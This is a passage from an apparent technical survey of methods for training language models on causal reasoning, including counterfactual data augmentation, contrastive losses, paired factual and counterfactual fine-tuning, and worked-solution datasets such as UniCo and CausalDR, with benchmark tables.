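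Revising reviews may create a new shortcut, since BERT distinguished revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. In principle, a model could learn that "horror" indicates a bad review in an original and a good one in a revision, which would defeat the purpose of the pair.

The results for natural language inference did not generalize well to other data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding counterfactual revisions helped, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples. On some difficult tests, the revisions made models less robust. Editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one, so paying people for edits had no obvious advantage. That argument doesn't apply to program-generated causal questions, because the program can edit them at almost no cost.

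### What the edits leave out

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) attributes the mixed results to the narrowness of the edits. Suppose a picture shows two children eating pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in "two children are eating" makes the description false, but so does changing "two" to "three". If the training pairs change only verbs, each number appears equally often in true and false descriptions, so a simple model learns to ignore the number, as it would any other relevant feature that the edits never change.

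They show this mathematically for a linear model. Some features genuinely indicate the label, while others do so only in the training data. If the edits reach all the genuine features, training recovers the ideal model exactly. If they reach only some, the remaining genuine features get zero weight, just like the spurious ones. Let the genuine and spurious signals be equally strong, with a combined strength of 1 each and noise of variance 1, and let a be the fraction of the genuine signal that the edits reach. On new data where the spurious features carry no information, the average squared difference from the ideal model's predictions is

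without edits: 1/6

with partial edits: (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

The two are equal at a = 1/2, so edits that reach less than half of the genuine signal do more harm than good. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 77%, but their equations give 50%.

They also tested this on Kaushik and colleagues' sentence pairs. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half originals and half edits. The columns show accuracy on test examples with different types of edit.

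| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Compared with ordinary training, training on insertions made the model better at insertions but worse at the other two types. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because the category is broad and overlaps with the others. Transfer was also broader when Joshi and He repeated the experiment with yes-or-no questions about short passages. There, training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit they tested, by 2 to 12 points.

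Edits can also strengthen a shortcut. Workers often created a contradiction by adding "not" or "no", so these words predicted contradiction even better in the edited data than in the originals. On examples that contain such a word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after ordinary training and 55.7% after training on the edited data.

More capable models may also have less to gain. When Joshi and He used all types of edit together and tested on sentences from other sources, BERT did about equally well with edited data (60.2%) and ordinary data (59.7%). RoBERTa, which had more pre-training, did worse with edited data (70.0%) than with ordinary data (73.8%).

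### Contrastive training

Later researchers changed how models learn from the pairs. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, argue that the usual training loss adds to the problem, because putting weight on the edited words is the easiest way to separate the two members. They put both members in the same training batch and add a contrastive loss:

−log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

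Here s⁺ is the similarity between the model's internal representations of two examples with the same label. Each s⁻ is the similarity between the representations of two examples with different labels, including an example and its edited twin, and τ controls how strongly the loss separates them. Comparing an example with its twin focuses the model on the edit. The other examples differ in many ways at once, so separating them also requires the model to use the rest of the text.

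Qiu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on Kaushik and colleagues' sentence pairs and tested it on five sets of examples from outside the training data. One set adds an irrelevant negation to each example.

| Training | Average of the five tests | Negation test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Edited data, shuffled | 63.8% | 45.8% |
| Edited data, twins in the same batch | 66.0% | 54.4% |
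| The same, with contrastive loss | 66.8% | 55.2% |

The results with shuffled data match Joshi and He's objection, but when twins are in the same batch, the edited data do better than ordinary examples on both measures. This didn't work for every model. With BERT, the full method scored slightly below ordinary training on the negation test, at 39.2% against 41.0%. With T5, putting twins together without the contrastive loss lowered the average.

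More edits per example also helped. T5 averaged 58.6% with one edit per original and 64.5% with four, while 20,000 ordinary examples gave 61.2%. Qiu and colleagues credit the variety of the edits, but the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) also found evidence for less uniform edits in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, where the looser rewrites of film reviews they generated worked better in some settings than minimal edits made by hand.

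Contrastive training can also improve pair accuracy. Johnson and Marasović report an earlier experiment in which a loss computed on both members of a pair together raised T5's accuracy on a reading test from 65.7% to 76.6% per item and from 52.1% to 64.7% per pair. But when they tried a similar loss on questions about negation, the pair accuracy of the smaller of their two models barely changed from 42.9%.

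Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, do without human edits and compare a sentence with copies that lack certain words. They first have to decide which words cause a sentence to be positive or negative. The average effect of adding a word is a poor guide, because "excellent" makes little difference in a sentence that already contains "marvellous". They use two counterfactual quantities instead. For a positive word, these are

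necessity = 1 − P(positive | without the word) / P(positive | with the word)

sufficiency = 1 − P(negative | with the word) / P(negative | without the word)

Suppose 90% of sentences with "excellent" are positive, compared with 60% of otherwise similar sentences without it. The word's average effect is only 0.30, and its necessity is 0.33, since most of the positive sentences with it would have been positive anyway. Its sufficiency is 0.75, since adding it would turn three quarters of the negative sentences without it positive. Words that score high on the two measures combined count as causal. The model is then trained to keep a sentence's representation stable when the spurious words are removed and to change it when the causal ones are.

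Cheng and colleagues trained three models on each of three review collections in turn and tested them on the other two. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in all 18 comparisons, by about 2 points on average. The formulas assume that a positive word never makes a sentence more negative. This is false for "not excellent", so negation is a weak point for this method too.

### When a pair teaches a causal rule

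These experiments used classifiers much smaller than today's language models, and none of the tasks required reasoning about causes. No exact rule determines which words in a review affect its sentiment. The answer to a formal causal question, however, follows from a causal model, so a program can check whether an edit changes it. Vashishtha and colleagues run a similar check on their word problems by varying the hidden value, and they generate a new problem if the answer stays the same.

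The wording of an edit can give the answer away even when the answer key is correct. In the drug pair, "coin" goes with "yes" and "doctors" with "no", so a model could learn to answer "yes" whenever it sees "coin", just as the sentence classifiers learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. To prevent this, the training data need cases where a coin toss appears but the answer is "no". For example, a coin could decide which ward each patient sleeps in while doctors still choose who gets the drug. The data also need cases of randomised treatment that don't mention a coin. Pairs of good and bad solutions have the same problem. If the bad ones are usually longer, preference training may teach the model to be brief.

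The edits also have to cover the causal facts that matter. Pairs about coins and doctors can teach a model, at most, to recognize when a raw comparison is safe. Teaching it what to adjust for when the comparison isn't safe would require pairs such as the one in which Z is either the severity of the disease or a side effect of the drug.

Answer-flipping pairs mainly correct a model that reacts too little to changes. Edits that preserve the answer keep a model from reacting too much, as Joshi and He note. *Vernier* (Yu, 2026) applies such edits to CLadder by replacing variable names with placeholders like X₁. In one item, a husband has a 77% chance of setting the alarm, which has a 76% chance of ringing if he does and a 26% chance if he doesn't. The overall probability that it rings is 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 = 0.645, whatever the variables are called, yet models often answer the two versions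 differently.

Yu trained models to answer both versions correctly, with a penalty when their answers disagreed. Training without the penalty still closed most of the gap on CLadder, but only part of it on other causal tests. The full method worked for Qwen and Llama models but ran into problems with Phi-3 and Gemma. The gap can also shrink because a model got worse on the original wording, so evaluators have to check accuracy on each version separately. Yu says that even a real improvement doesn't prove deeper causal understanding.

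High pair accuracy is stronger evidence if the test pairs come from a different source than the training pairs. Gardner and colleagues deliberately provided no contrast sets for training, because models could learn the patterns of the people who wrote them. They also warn that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't confirm success, since nobody can write every possible variation. Program-generated questions contain patterns too, as Clarke and colleagues showed for CLadder. A demanding test would use a type of edit that was missing from training, such as reversing a causal arrow after training only on pairs that add or remove a common cause.

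## Fine-tuning on matched factual and counterfactual questions

Hüyük and colleagues trained Phi-3 Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, on pairs of questions about the same case. One question in each pair asked what happens, and the other asked what would happen if a cause changed. They then tested the model on causal relationships that the training had left out.

### Two questions about one case

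Each problem has a cause X and an effect Y, which are either present (1) or absent (0), and a context U, which holds all the other facts of the case. The context determines both variables:

X = f(U) and Y = g(X, U)

In the main puzzle, a host gives each guest at a party between 1 and 12 candies. Anna is happy if she gets at least 4, and Bill if he gets at least 6. Dave is happy if he gets at least 10 or if Anna and Bill are both happy. Anna's happiness is the cause, Dave's is the effect, and the numbers of candies are the context.

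The factual question gives the rules and the numbers and asks whether Dave is happy. The counterfactual question adds an assumption that reverses the cause. For example, if Anna got 5 candies, the model must suppose that she is unhappy anyway. The right answers follow from the rules, so the researchers could generate as many pairs as they wanted. The questions include every number, so they require no abduction.

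### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose Anna and Dave are both happy. Anna's happiness was necessary for Dave's if he would have been unhappy without it. Now suppose both are unhappy. Anna's happiness would have been sufficient if it would have made Dave happy. Pearl defines a probability for each:

probability of necessity = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

probability of sufficiency = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

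Here Y₀ and Y₁ are the values Y would take if someone set X to 0 or 1. In the blood-pressure example, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, so the drug's probability of sufficiency for survival was about 0.02.

*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) used these probabilities to test language models. In one problem, the cause is divisibility by 3 and the effect is divisibility by 6. No number stays divisible by 6 if it loses its factor of 3, so the probability of necessity is 1. Of the 267 numbers up to 400 that are not divisible by 3, 134 are even and would become divisible by 6 if they gained that factor, so the probability of sufficiency is 0.50. GPT-4's answers implied a probability of necessity of 0.984 and a probability of sufficiency of 0.505.

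A model can match these averages and still answer individual questions wrongly, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Hüyük and colleagues therefore check each case separately. A model's two answers together imply one of three verdicts: the cause was necessary, it was not necessary, or the question doesn't apply because the cause or the effect was absent. The necessity inconsistency rate is the share of cases in which this verdict is wrong. The sufficiency inconsistency rate is the same measure for sufficiency, which applies only when the cause and the effect are both absent.

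The table shows why measuring factual and counterfactual accuracy separately isn't enough. It lists four invented cases from the candy puzzle, with the correct answer first and a hypothetical model's answer second.

| Candies for Anna, Bill, Dave | Is Dave happy? | Would he be if Anna were unhappy? | Was Anna's happiness necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 3 | yes / yes | no / yes | yes / no |
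| 9, 8, 2 | yes / no | no / no | yes / doesn't arise |
| 6, 2, 11 | yes / yes | yes / no | no / yes |
| 8, 10, 12 | yes / no | yes / yes | no / doesn't arise |

If we add four cases in which Anna is unhappy and the model answers both questions correctly, its accuracy is 75% on factual questions and 75% on counterfactual ones. Yet it is still wrong about necessity in every case where the question arises, so its necessity inconsistency rate is 4/8, or 50%. If the same four mistakes fell in only two of the cases, both accuracies would still be 75%, but the rate would be 25%. Pair accuracy also depends on how the mistakes are distributed across cases.

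Necessity and sufficiency do not cover cases in which only the cause or only the effect is present. Hüyük and colleagues add two similar rates for these and average all four. From their definitions, the average works out as

½ × P(factual answer wrong) + ¼ × P(factual answer right, counterfactual answer wrong)

A factual mistake therefore carries twice the penalty of a counterfactual one, and a counterfactual mistake adds no penalty if the factual answer is already wrong. A model can improve its score a lot just by getting better at factual questions.

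### Three ways to train on the pairs

The researchers used 100 cases for each causal relationship and built three kinds of training set from them.

1. **Supervised demonstrations.** Another model, Llama 3 8B, received each question with the correct first word, "Yes" or "No", and completed the answer. Phi-3 Mini then trained to reproduce these answers to both questions, which it saw as separate items.
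2. **Preferences over single answers.** Phi-3 Mini answered each question ten times, and Llama 3 8B reduced each answer to a yes or a no. DPO then trained Phi-3 Mini to prefer its correct answers to its incorrect ones. A question that it always got right, or always got wrong, supplied no training pairs.
3. **Causal consistency feedback.** Phi-3 Mini answered the factual question and then the counterfactual one in the same dialogue, so its first answer was part of the input for its second. Each dialogue earned one point for each of the four verdicts it got right, and DPO trained the model to prefer dialogues with more points.

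In the third method, a dialogue earns 4 points if both the factual and counterfactual answers are right, 3 if only the factual answer is right, and 2 if the factual answer is wrong, even if the counterfactual answer is right.

### Results on the relationships used in training

For the candy puzzle, Hüyük and colleagues also trained versions of the model on only factual or only counterfactual questions, using twice as many cases to keep the number of questions equal. These versions made fewer errors on the kind of question they had trained on, but their sufficiency inconsistency rate did not improve. Supervised training on both kinds lowered the sufficiency inconsistency rate and the factual error rate, but not the counterfactual error rate. Causal consistency feedback substantially lowered all three rates.

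They reported only sufficiency for this test because they considered Anna's happiness more sufficient than necessary for Dave's, but their own rules imply the opposite. When Anna and Dave are both unhappy, Anna's happiness would be sufficient for Dave's if Bill is happy, which has a probability of 7/12, or 0.58. The probability of necessity is higher, at 7/11, or 0.64.

They then tried three more realistic problems. In one, the model decides whether a breast cancer patient should have surgery or other therapy, given the type and size of the tumour and whether it has reached the lymph nodes. In another, it identifies faults on a power line from three measurements. The last is a school maths problem in which Carla is downloading a file and her computer will restart after 100 minutes. The table shows the average inconsistency rate for each relationship. The factual-only version again had twice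 as many cases.

| Relationship | Untrained | SFT, factual only | SFT, both | DPO, both | Causal consistency feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer treatment | 17.1% | 6.9% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Power-line faults | 14.5% | 8.1% | 2.3% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| File size → total time | 27.4% | 17.8% | 13.9% | 13.4% | 18.0% |
| File size → restart | 31.5% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 9.1% | 10.3% |
| Restart → total time | 31.8% | 24.9% | 19.9% | 15.3% | 13.7% |

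Counterfactual training clearly helps. On the breast cancer problem, supervised training on both factual and counterfactual questions cut counterfactual errors from 28.9% to 0.1%, while training on factual questions alone left them at 21.4%. The case for causal consistency feedback is weaker, because this method did better than ordinary DPO on three of the five relationships and worse on the other two. Averaged over all five, inconsistency fell to 47% of the untrained model's level with causal consistency feedback, 51% with DPO and 44% with supervised training.

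### Transfer to other relationships

A model that does well on the relationship it trained on may have learned only how to answer that one question. Hüyük and colleagues therefore tested four kinds of transfer within the same story, one of which has two versions:

| Transfer | Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A → C | A → D |
| Common effect | A → D | B → D |
| Inductive | A → B and B → C | A → C |
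| Deductive, cause-based | A → B and A → C | B → C |
| Deductive, effect-based | A → C and B → C | A → B |

In the candy puzzle, inductive transfer worked best, probably because the training covers every step. To work out how Anna's happiness affects Cory's through Bill's, the model has to find Anna's effect on Bill and then Bill's effect on Cory, and it has practised both. In deductive transfer, the model has practised the whole chain and one link, and must work out the other.

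Deduction still worked to some extent when A affected C only through B. When A also affected C directly, no method clearly improved cause-based deduction. Hüyük and colleagues explain that changing A can't separate its direct effect on C from its effect through B, so the model needs examples of interventions on B.

Their puzzle is an extreme example of this. Bill is happy if Anna is happy or if he has at least 7 candies. Cory is happy if Anna and Bill are both happy or if he has at least 9 candies. Bill is always happy when Anna is, so "Anna and Bill are both happy" means the same as "Anna is happy" unless someone intervenes on Bill. No training question does this, so a model can ignore Bill in every training question about Cory and always be right. The shortcut fails at test time, when the model must predict what would happen if Bill were unhappy while Anna was happy. The question states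 the full rule, so a careful reader could still answer it, but the training never rewarded using the part about Bill.

Induction has no such clear advantage in the realistic problems. The download problem also has a direct effect, since a larger file takes longer with or without a restart, but cause-based deduction reduced average inconsistency there by 30% to 49%, depending on the method, and induction by 34% to 48%.

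The error rates also suggest that much of the transfer was not causal. The table shows errors before and after supervised training on both kinds of question. The last column shows counterfactual errors after training on factual questions only, with twice as many cases.

| Transfer and problem | Factual errors | Counterfactual errors | Counterfactual errors, factual-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
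| Common cause, cancer | 24% → 26% | 29% → 38% | 26% |
| Common cause, power line | 16% → 14% | 27% → 34% | 36% |
| Common effect, cancer | 24% → 1% | 29% → 20% | 21% |
| Common effect, power line | 16% → 1% | 27% → 26% | 32% |
| Inductive, power line | 16% → 1% | 27% → 20% | 33% |
| Inductive, download | 47% → 24% | 26% → 27% | 28% |
| Deductive (cause), cancer | 24% → 1% | 29% → 22% | 22% |
| Deductive (cause), download | 47% → 25% | 59% → 54% | 60% |
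| Deductive (effect), download | 50% → 47% | 51% → 49% | 46% |

Most of the improvement is in factual answers, as expected for common-effect transfer, where training and testing use the same factual question. In the inductive download test, the average inconsistency rate fell from 27.4% to 17.0% even though counterfactual errors rose slightly. The best evidence for causal transfer comes from the inductive power-line test, where counterfactual errors fell to 20% with paired training but rose to 33% with factual training alone.

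Fine-tuning often made the model worse at common-cause transfer. After causal consistency feedback on the breast cancer problem, factual errors rose from 24% to 80%, far worse than guessing. The model was trained on questions about one treatment and tested on questions about the other. It probably kept giving the answer for the first treatment, which would nearly always be wrong for the second because no patient gets both under the problem's rules.

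### How much comes from the pairing

Training on pairs adds counterfactual questions to factual training and matches them to factual questions about the same cases. The experiments show that the added questions help on the trained relationship, but they can't show whether the matching helps. Hüyük and colleagues didn't run the comparison needed to test that, with a model trained on the same mix of questions but with each question about a different case. They kept the cases the same because the number of cases is fixed in practice, as with a hospital's patients.

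The supervised method treats the two questions as separate items and still had the lowest average inconsistency on the trained relationships, so its results give little reason to credit the matching. Comparing causal consistency feedback with ordinary DPO is a better test of whether judging two answers together helps, although the format also changes from single questions to dialogues. Causal consistency feedback did better than DPO in common-effect and deductive transfer tests but worse in common-cause and inductive ones.

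Adding more factual data sometimes worked better. The next table shows average inconsistency as a fraction of the untrained model's, so lower is better and values above 1 mean that training made the model more inconsistent. The last row comes from the detailed results because the published averages for that row don't match them.

| Test | DPO, factual only, twice the cases | DPO, both | Causal consistency feedback |
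|---|---|---|---|
| Trained relationship | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Common cause | 1.67 | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| Common effect | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Inductive | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Deductive, cause-based | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Deductive, effect-based | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

In both kinds of deduction, the model trained on no counterfactual questions did best. It even made fewer counterfactual errors on the restart question in the download problem (23%) than the models trained on counterfactual questions (39% and 40%). When new cases are easy to produce, as they are for program-generated questions, a developer might do better to collect more of them than to add a counterfactual to each. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) pursue another option, a consistency check that doesn't require an answer key for the counterfactuals.

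### Yes-or-no worlds and fixed templates

Because causes and effects are binary, random guessing gets half the answers right, and the questions don't test how large an effect is. The method can handle quantities only by turning them into events. In the download problem, the cause is whether the file is twice as large and the effect is whether the download takes more than 120 minutes. A model could pass such a test without calculating how many minutes the larger file would add.

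The wording is just as narrow. Only a few values and the final question change within each problem, and every transfer test reuses the training story. Nobody tested whether a model trained on the candy party problem would do better on the power line problem. The realistic problems are also simpler than they sound. For example, under the breast cancer rules, patients with some tumour types get neither surgery nor therapy if the tumour is small but has reached the lymph nodes. *RE-IMAGINE* could add variety because it generates such questions automatically from existing maths problems, but it used the two inconsistency rates only to compare models on 50 questions, not to train them.

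All the evidence on training comes from one small model, Phi-3 Mini, which had to answer as concisely as possible. Hüyük and colleagues left out chain-of-thought prompting because they saw it as complementary to fine-tuning. When they asked the model, without fine-tuning, to write the download problem as equations, its equations treated the restart as certain. Those equations can't be used to work out what would have happened without a restart, and none of the three training sets trained the model to write better ones.

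## Supervised fine-tuning on worked causal solutions

A worked solution shows a model the steps of a calculation as well as its result. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early research on this kind of training focused on building the data, typically by having a stronger model write the solutions or by generating them automatically. Causal questions can combine these methods. A program computes the exact answer from the causal model, and a teacher language model writes the steps.

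### From a random graph to a question

Dai and colleagues built UniCo this way. Their generator starts with a few variables that have no causes and adds others one at a time, each with one or two direct causes among those already there. It rejects any graph with the same shape as an earlier one and shuffles the variable names so the numbering doesn't reveal the causal order. This gave 4,238 graphs for training and 372 for testing. Every variable is yes-or-no, so a variable with two direct causes needs four probabilities.

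The generator then picks one of 18 question types, six from each level of the ladder. Thirteen types have numerical answers, such as the average effect of a treatment. The other five require a yes-or-no judgement about the graph, such as whether adjusting for a certain variable would block every back-door path. The generator discards questions whose answer is zero only because nothing connects the variables. It also limits the share of causally naive questions, which can be answered with a calculation from a lower level.

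Finally, a program computes the exact answer. The question is written as symbols, a Python program or a story. For stories, one language model matches the variables to people and events in a real text, such as a news report, and a second model writes the narrative. Automatic checks reject stories with leftover symbols or missing numbers.

In one story, a bishop's remarks cause a dispute with the Argentine government. The dispute escalates with probability 0.9. Escalation affects whether the bishop doubles down, whether the government strips him of his post, and whether the public sees a threat to religious freedom. The bishop's behaviour also affects the government's decision, which affects public opinion.

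| | Bishop doubles down | Government strips him, if he doubles down / stays quiet | Public sees a threat, if stripped / not stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute escalates | 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.1 |
| Dispute stays contained | 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.7 |

Dai and colleagues ask three questions about this world, one from each level. These probabilities and UniCo's rules give the following answers:

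| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How much more likely is the public to see a threat when the bishop doubles down than when he stays quiet? | −0.093 |
| Intervention | Where the government strips him of his post, how much does forcing him to double down, rather than stay quiet, change that probability? | −0.103 |
| Counterfactual | Where the government left him in his post, how likely would the public have been to see a threat had he been forced to double down? | 0.194 |

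The last two answers depend on conventions that the story leaves out. For counterfactual questions, UniCo assumes that a separate hidden draw determines what the government would do in each situation, so knowing that it kept a bishop who stayed quiet gives no information about what it would have done if he had doubled down. In the causal models of Chen and colleagues, a single hidden draw determines a variable's response to every situation, and the same probabilities give 0.119 instead of 0.194. Only the program version of this example specifies the hidden draws.

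The intervention question can be read in two ways. The program first forces the bishop's behaviour and then keeps the runs in which the government strips him of his post. A reader of the story could instead consider the cases in which the government actually stripped him of it, which would make the answer −0.023. Dai and colleagues found no faults in a sample of 50 of their questions, but their check may have missed ambiguities like these.

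### Who writes the solutions

Three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters served as teachers. Each tried every question twice, and a program kept a randomly chosen attempt that reached the right answer. If all six attempts failed, it kept a wrong one. Dai and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it may have been common, since two of the three teachers scored only 34.9% and 37.3% on UniCo's test. The filter also can't detect bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, six random guesses would include at least one right answer 98% of the time.

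Chen and colleagues' teacher avoids failed attempts because it only rewrites a symbolic solution that a program has filled in from templates. Errors in the template therefore carry over into the teacher's text. In the traffic example with the faulty answer key, the teacher has to produce a justification for the wrong answer.

### Results on UniCo and on other tests

The training set has 66,603 questions with one solution each: 27,220 in symbols, 19,720 as programs and 19,663 as stories. After two passes of training on this set, Qwen3-4B rose from 24.2% to 51.2% on new questions of the same 18 types, Qwen3-8B from 25.1% to 53.0%, and Olmo-3-7B from 24.4% to 38.2%. All three scored higher than the 32-billion-parameter teachers from their own model families. This is possible because the filter picks from six attempts by three teachers, so the solutions are better than any one teacher's usual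 work.

One story question shows what the training can change. A research aircraft carries an extra sensor on 12.9% of its flights. The sensor affects both whether the crew uses a dust collector and whether the flight produces useful data. The question is how much using the collector would change the chance of useful data. The untrained Qwen3-8B let the collector's usual causes influence its use even after the intervention, and got +0.1082. The trained model weighted flights with and without the sensor by their overall frequency:

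(0.871 × 0.564 + 0.129 × 0.728) − (0.871 × 0.716 + 0.129 × 0.633) = −0.1201

This is the backdoor adjustment from the drug example, and the answer is correct.

Progress was uneven across question types. For Qwen3-4B, the largest gain was on judging back-door adjustment, from 38.2% to 84.0%. The untrained score is below what guessing would give if the answers were balanced, so part of this gain may come from fixing a systematic error or badly formatted answers. The smallest gain was on counterfactual probabilities given some evidence, from 21.6% to 33.4%. Many of these questions require abduction.

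Dai and colleagues also tested the models on seven outside benchmarks and compared UniCo with two other training sets, CauGym (by Chen and colleagues) and CausalDR. CausalDR, from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), has solutions that begin with a written-out causal graph. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-4B.

| Test | Untrained | CausalDR | CauGym | UniCo |
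|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH (everyday causal judgements) | 46.0 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 55.2 |
| Com² (commonsense scenarios) | 72.9 | 69.5 | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| CaLM (mostly causal calculations) | 59.3 | 46.3 | 65.5 | 70.3 |
| CLadder | 71.2 | 82.0 | 75.2 | 79.0 |
| Executable Counterfactuals (programs) | 59.3 | 32.4 | 58.6 | 76.7 |
| Corr2Cause | 32.3 | 31.8 | 39.4 | 47.7 |
| CounterBench | 67.6 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 73.2 |
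| Average | 58.4 | 53.6 | 60.2 | 68.1 |

Qwen3-8B improved by a similar amount, from 59.6 to 68.7, and Olmo-3-7B improved less, from 56.8 to 62.0. Dai and colleagues report that UniCo beat the other two training sets by an average of 8.1 points. Its lead over the better of the two for each model is 5.6 points.

Some of these tests resemble the training data more than others. CaLM and CLadder also ask for calculations with yes-or-no variables, and UniCo includes counterfactual questions about programs. Corr2Cause is better evidence of transfer because a model must work out which graphs fit a set of correlations, whereas UniCo's questions include the graph. Results on everyday reasoning are mixed. The 9-point gain on BBEH comes from only 200 questions, and the trained Olmo model did slightly worse than the untrained one on Com².

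### What variety and filtering contribute

To test how much variety matters, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on different selections of 5,000 examples. Training on a single form (symbols, programs or stories) raised accuracy on that form by 20.4 points on average, but by only 7.6 points on the other two. Among the levels of the ladder, intervention questions were the best to train on alone, but training on them still gave a result 5.7 points below a full mixture. On the specialised sets' own kinds of question, the mixture raised accuracy by an average of 23.7 points, compared with 19.2 for the specialised sets.

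Scores differ between forms partly because the questions differ. The five yes-or-no question types about graphs appear only in symbols, where they make up more than a quarter of the test. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 35.4% on symbols, 16.1% on programs and 19.8% on stories, but its score on symbols would be about 28% without those five types. A model trained only on programs or only on stories also gets no practice at these types, which probably explains some of the weak transfer to symbols.

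The mixture of 5,000 examples produced most of the gain from the full training set, which is thirteen times as large. The average gain was 23.7 points for the mixture and 27.0 points for the full set, although the two averages weight the questions differently.

Filtering out naive questions had a much smaller effect. When Dai and colleagues left them at their natural rate, accuracy on UniCo's test was 1.7 points lower. Some of that difference may arise because the test limits naive questions in the same way as the filtered training set. The filter also hardly worked for questions that separate direct from indirect effects, about 90% of which remained naive.

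### Writing out the graph first

Li and colleagues call their method CDCR-SFT. It trains a model to list the variables, then the direct causes and effects of each, and only then to reason towards a yes or no. The questions come from CLadder. An example in the extended version, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (2025), concerns a husband and wife who may each set an alarm. The husband's choice affects his wife's, and the question is whether it makes the alarm more likely to ring apart from that influence. The solution writes out the graph and then holds the wife's behaviour at what it would be if her husband did nothing, when she sets the alarm 74% of the time:

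0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.32

The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, received CLadder's symbolic solution as a guide. In this example, the solution's final line of arithmetic is wrong. It gives 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.41) + 0.24 × (0.54 − 0.08) as 0.32, but the expression comes to 0.44. DeepSeek-R1 fixed the line.

The teacher had up to 15 attempts to match the answer key. If the key is wrong, only a faulty solution can pass this check. Li and colleagues removed 189 faulty questions, about 9% of the test set, but in the training set they reviewed or discarded only the questions on which every attempt had failed. About 6,350 solutions passed, and Li and colleagues expanded these into the 25,368 examples of CausalDR by shuffling the order of the variables and arrows in each graph. They also added 10,000 general instructions to keep the models from becoming too specialised.

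The table shows accuracy on CLadder. The first column gives the best of five prompting methods without training.

| Model | Prompting only | Trained on answers | Trained on graphs and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3% | 74.9% | 92.4% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 52.3% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% | 67.6% | 92.8% |

Gains on other tests were mostly much smaller. On 212 questions about everyday processes from the WIQA test, three of the models beat the best prompting method by about 3 points, and Baichuan2 beat it by 16.5. On HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up statements, the gains were between 0.2 and 4.9 points. Li and colleagues report an improvement of up to 11%, but they got that figure by comparing the trained Llama model with the worst of the five prompting methods.

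High scores on CLadder are also easier to reach than they look. Clarke and colleagues passed 94% by training on answers alone. CLadder's questions describe every arrow of the causal graph in words, so writing out the graph is mostly copying. For one WIQA question about frogs, the model had to invent the graph, and it did so inconsistently. It listed egg-laying as a cause of tadpole survival but left survival out of its list of egg-laying's effects.

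Worked solutions clearly helped more than bare answers, especially for Mistral and the DeepSeek model. But this comparison removes the graph and the reasoning together, so it can't show whether the graph matters. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) separated the two on Corr2Cause in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, using prompts instead of training. They gave Qwen3.5-27B instructions for the PC algorithm. In one run, it scored an F1 of 73.0 when it answered immediately, 67.6 when it first wrote an analysis in prose, and 86.4 when it first wrote a graph in a fixed format. Over three runs, writing the graph raised the score by 9 points on average.

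The model also used the graph it was given. When Sun and colleagues hid the correlations and substituted a valid graph that implied the opposite answer, the model switched its answer in 90% of cases, compared with 28% when the correlations were visible. Most of the remaining errors came from building the graph, a step that CLadder's questions make easy. Graphs lowered accuracy on puzzles about family relationships, where two GPT-5.6 models scored 18% and 22% with a graph, compared with 71% and 55% with prose.

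CausalDR did poorly in Dai and colleagues' comparison. It raised Qwen3-4B's score on CLadder, the source of its questions, but lowered the model's score on Executable Counterfactuals from 59.3 to 32.4. On the same test, Qwen3-8B fell from 60.1 to 36.6 and Olmo-3-7B from 59.9 to 50.5. Dai and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting to the source benchmark.

The answer format may explain part of the drop. Every CausalDR solution ends in yes or no, while Executable Counterfactuals requires numerical answers. Qwen3-4B's other large loss was on CaLM, which also includes numerical questions, and its score rose on CounterBench's yes-or-no questions. The training was also intensive. Dai and colleagues matched the number of training steps across data sets, which meant about five passes through CausalDR. Because each solution appears there in four shuffled versions, the models were trained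 on the same reasoning about 21 times. Dai and colleagues also updated all of each model's parameters, whereas Li and colleagues had trained only a small set of added ones. The result is therefore strong evidence against using this data in this way, but weaker evidence against teaching models to write graphs.

### Teaching rules by demonstration

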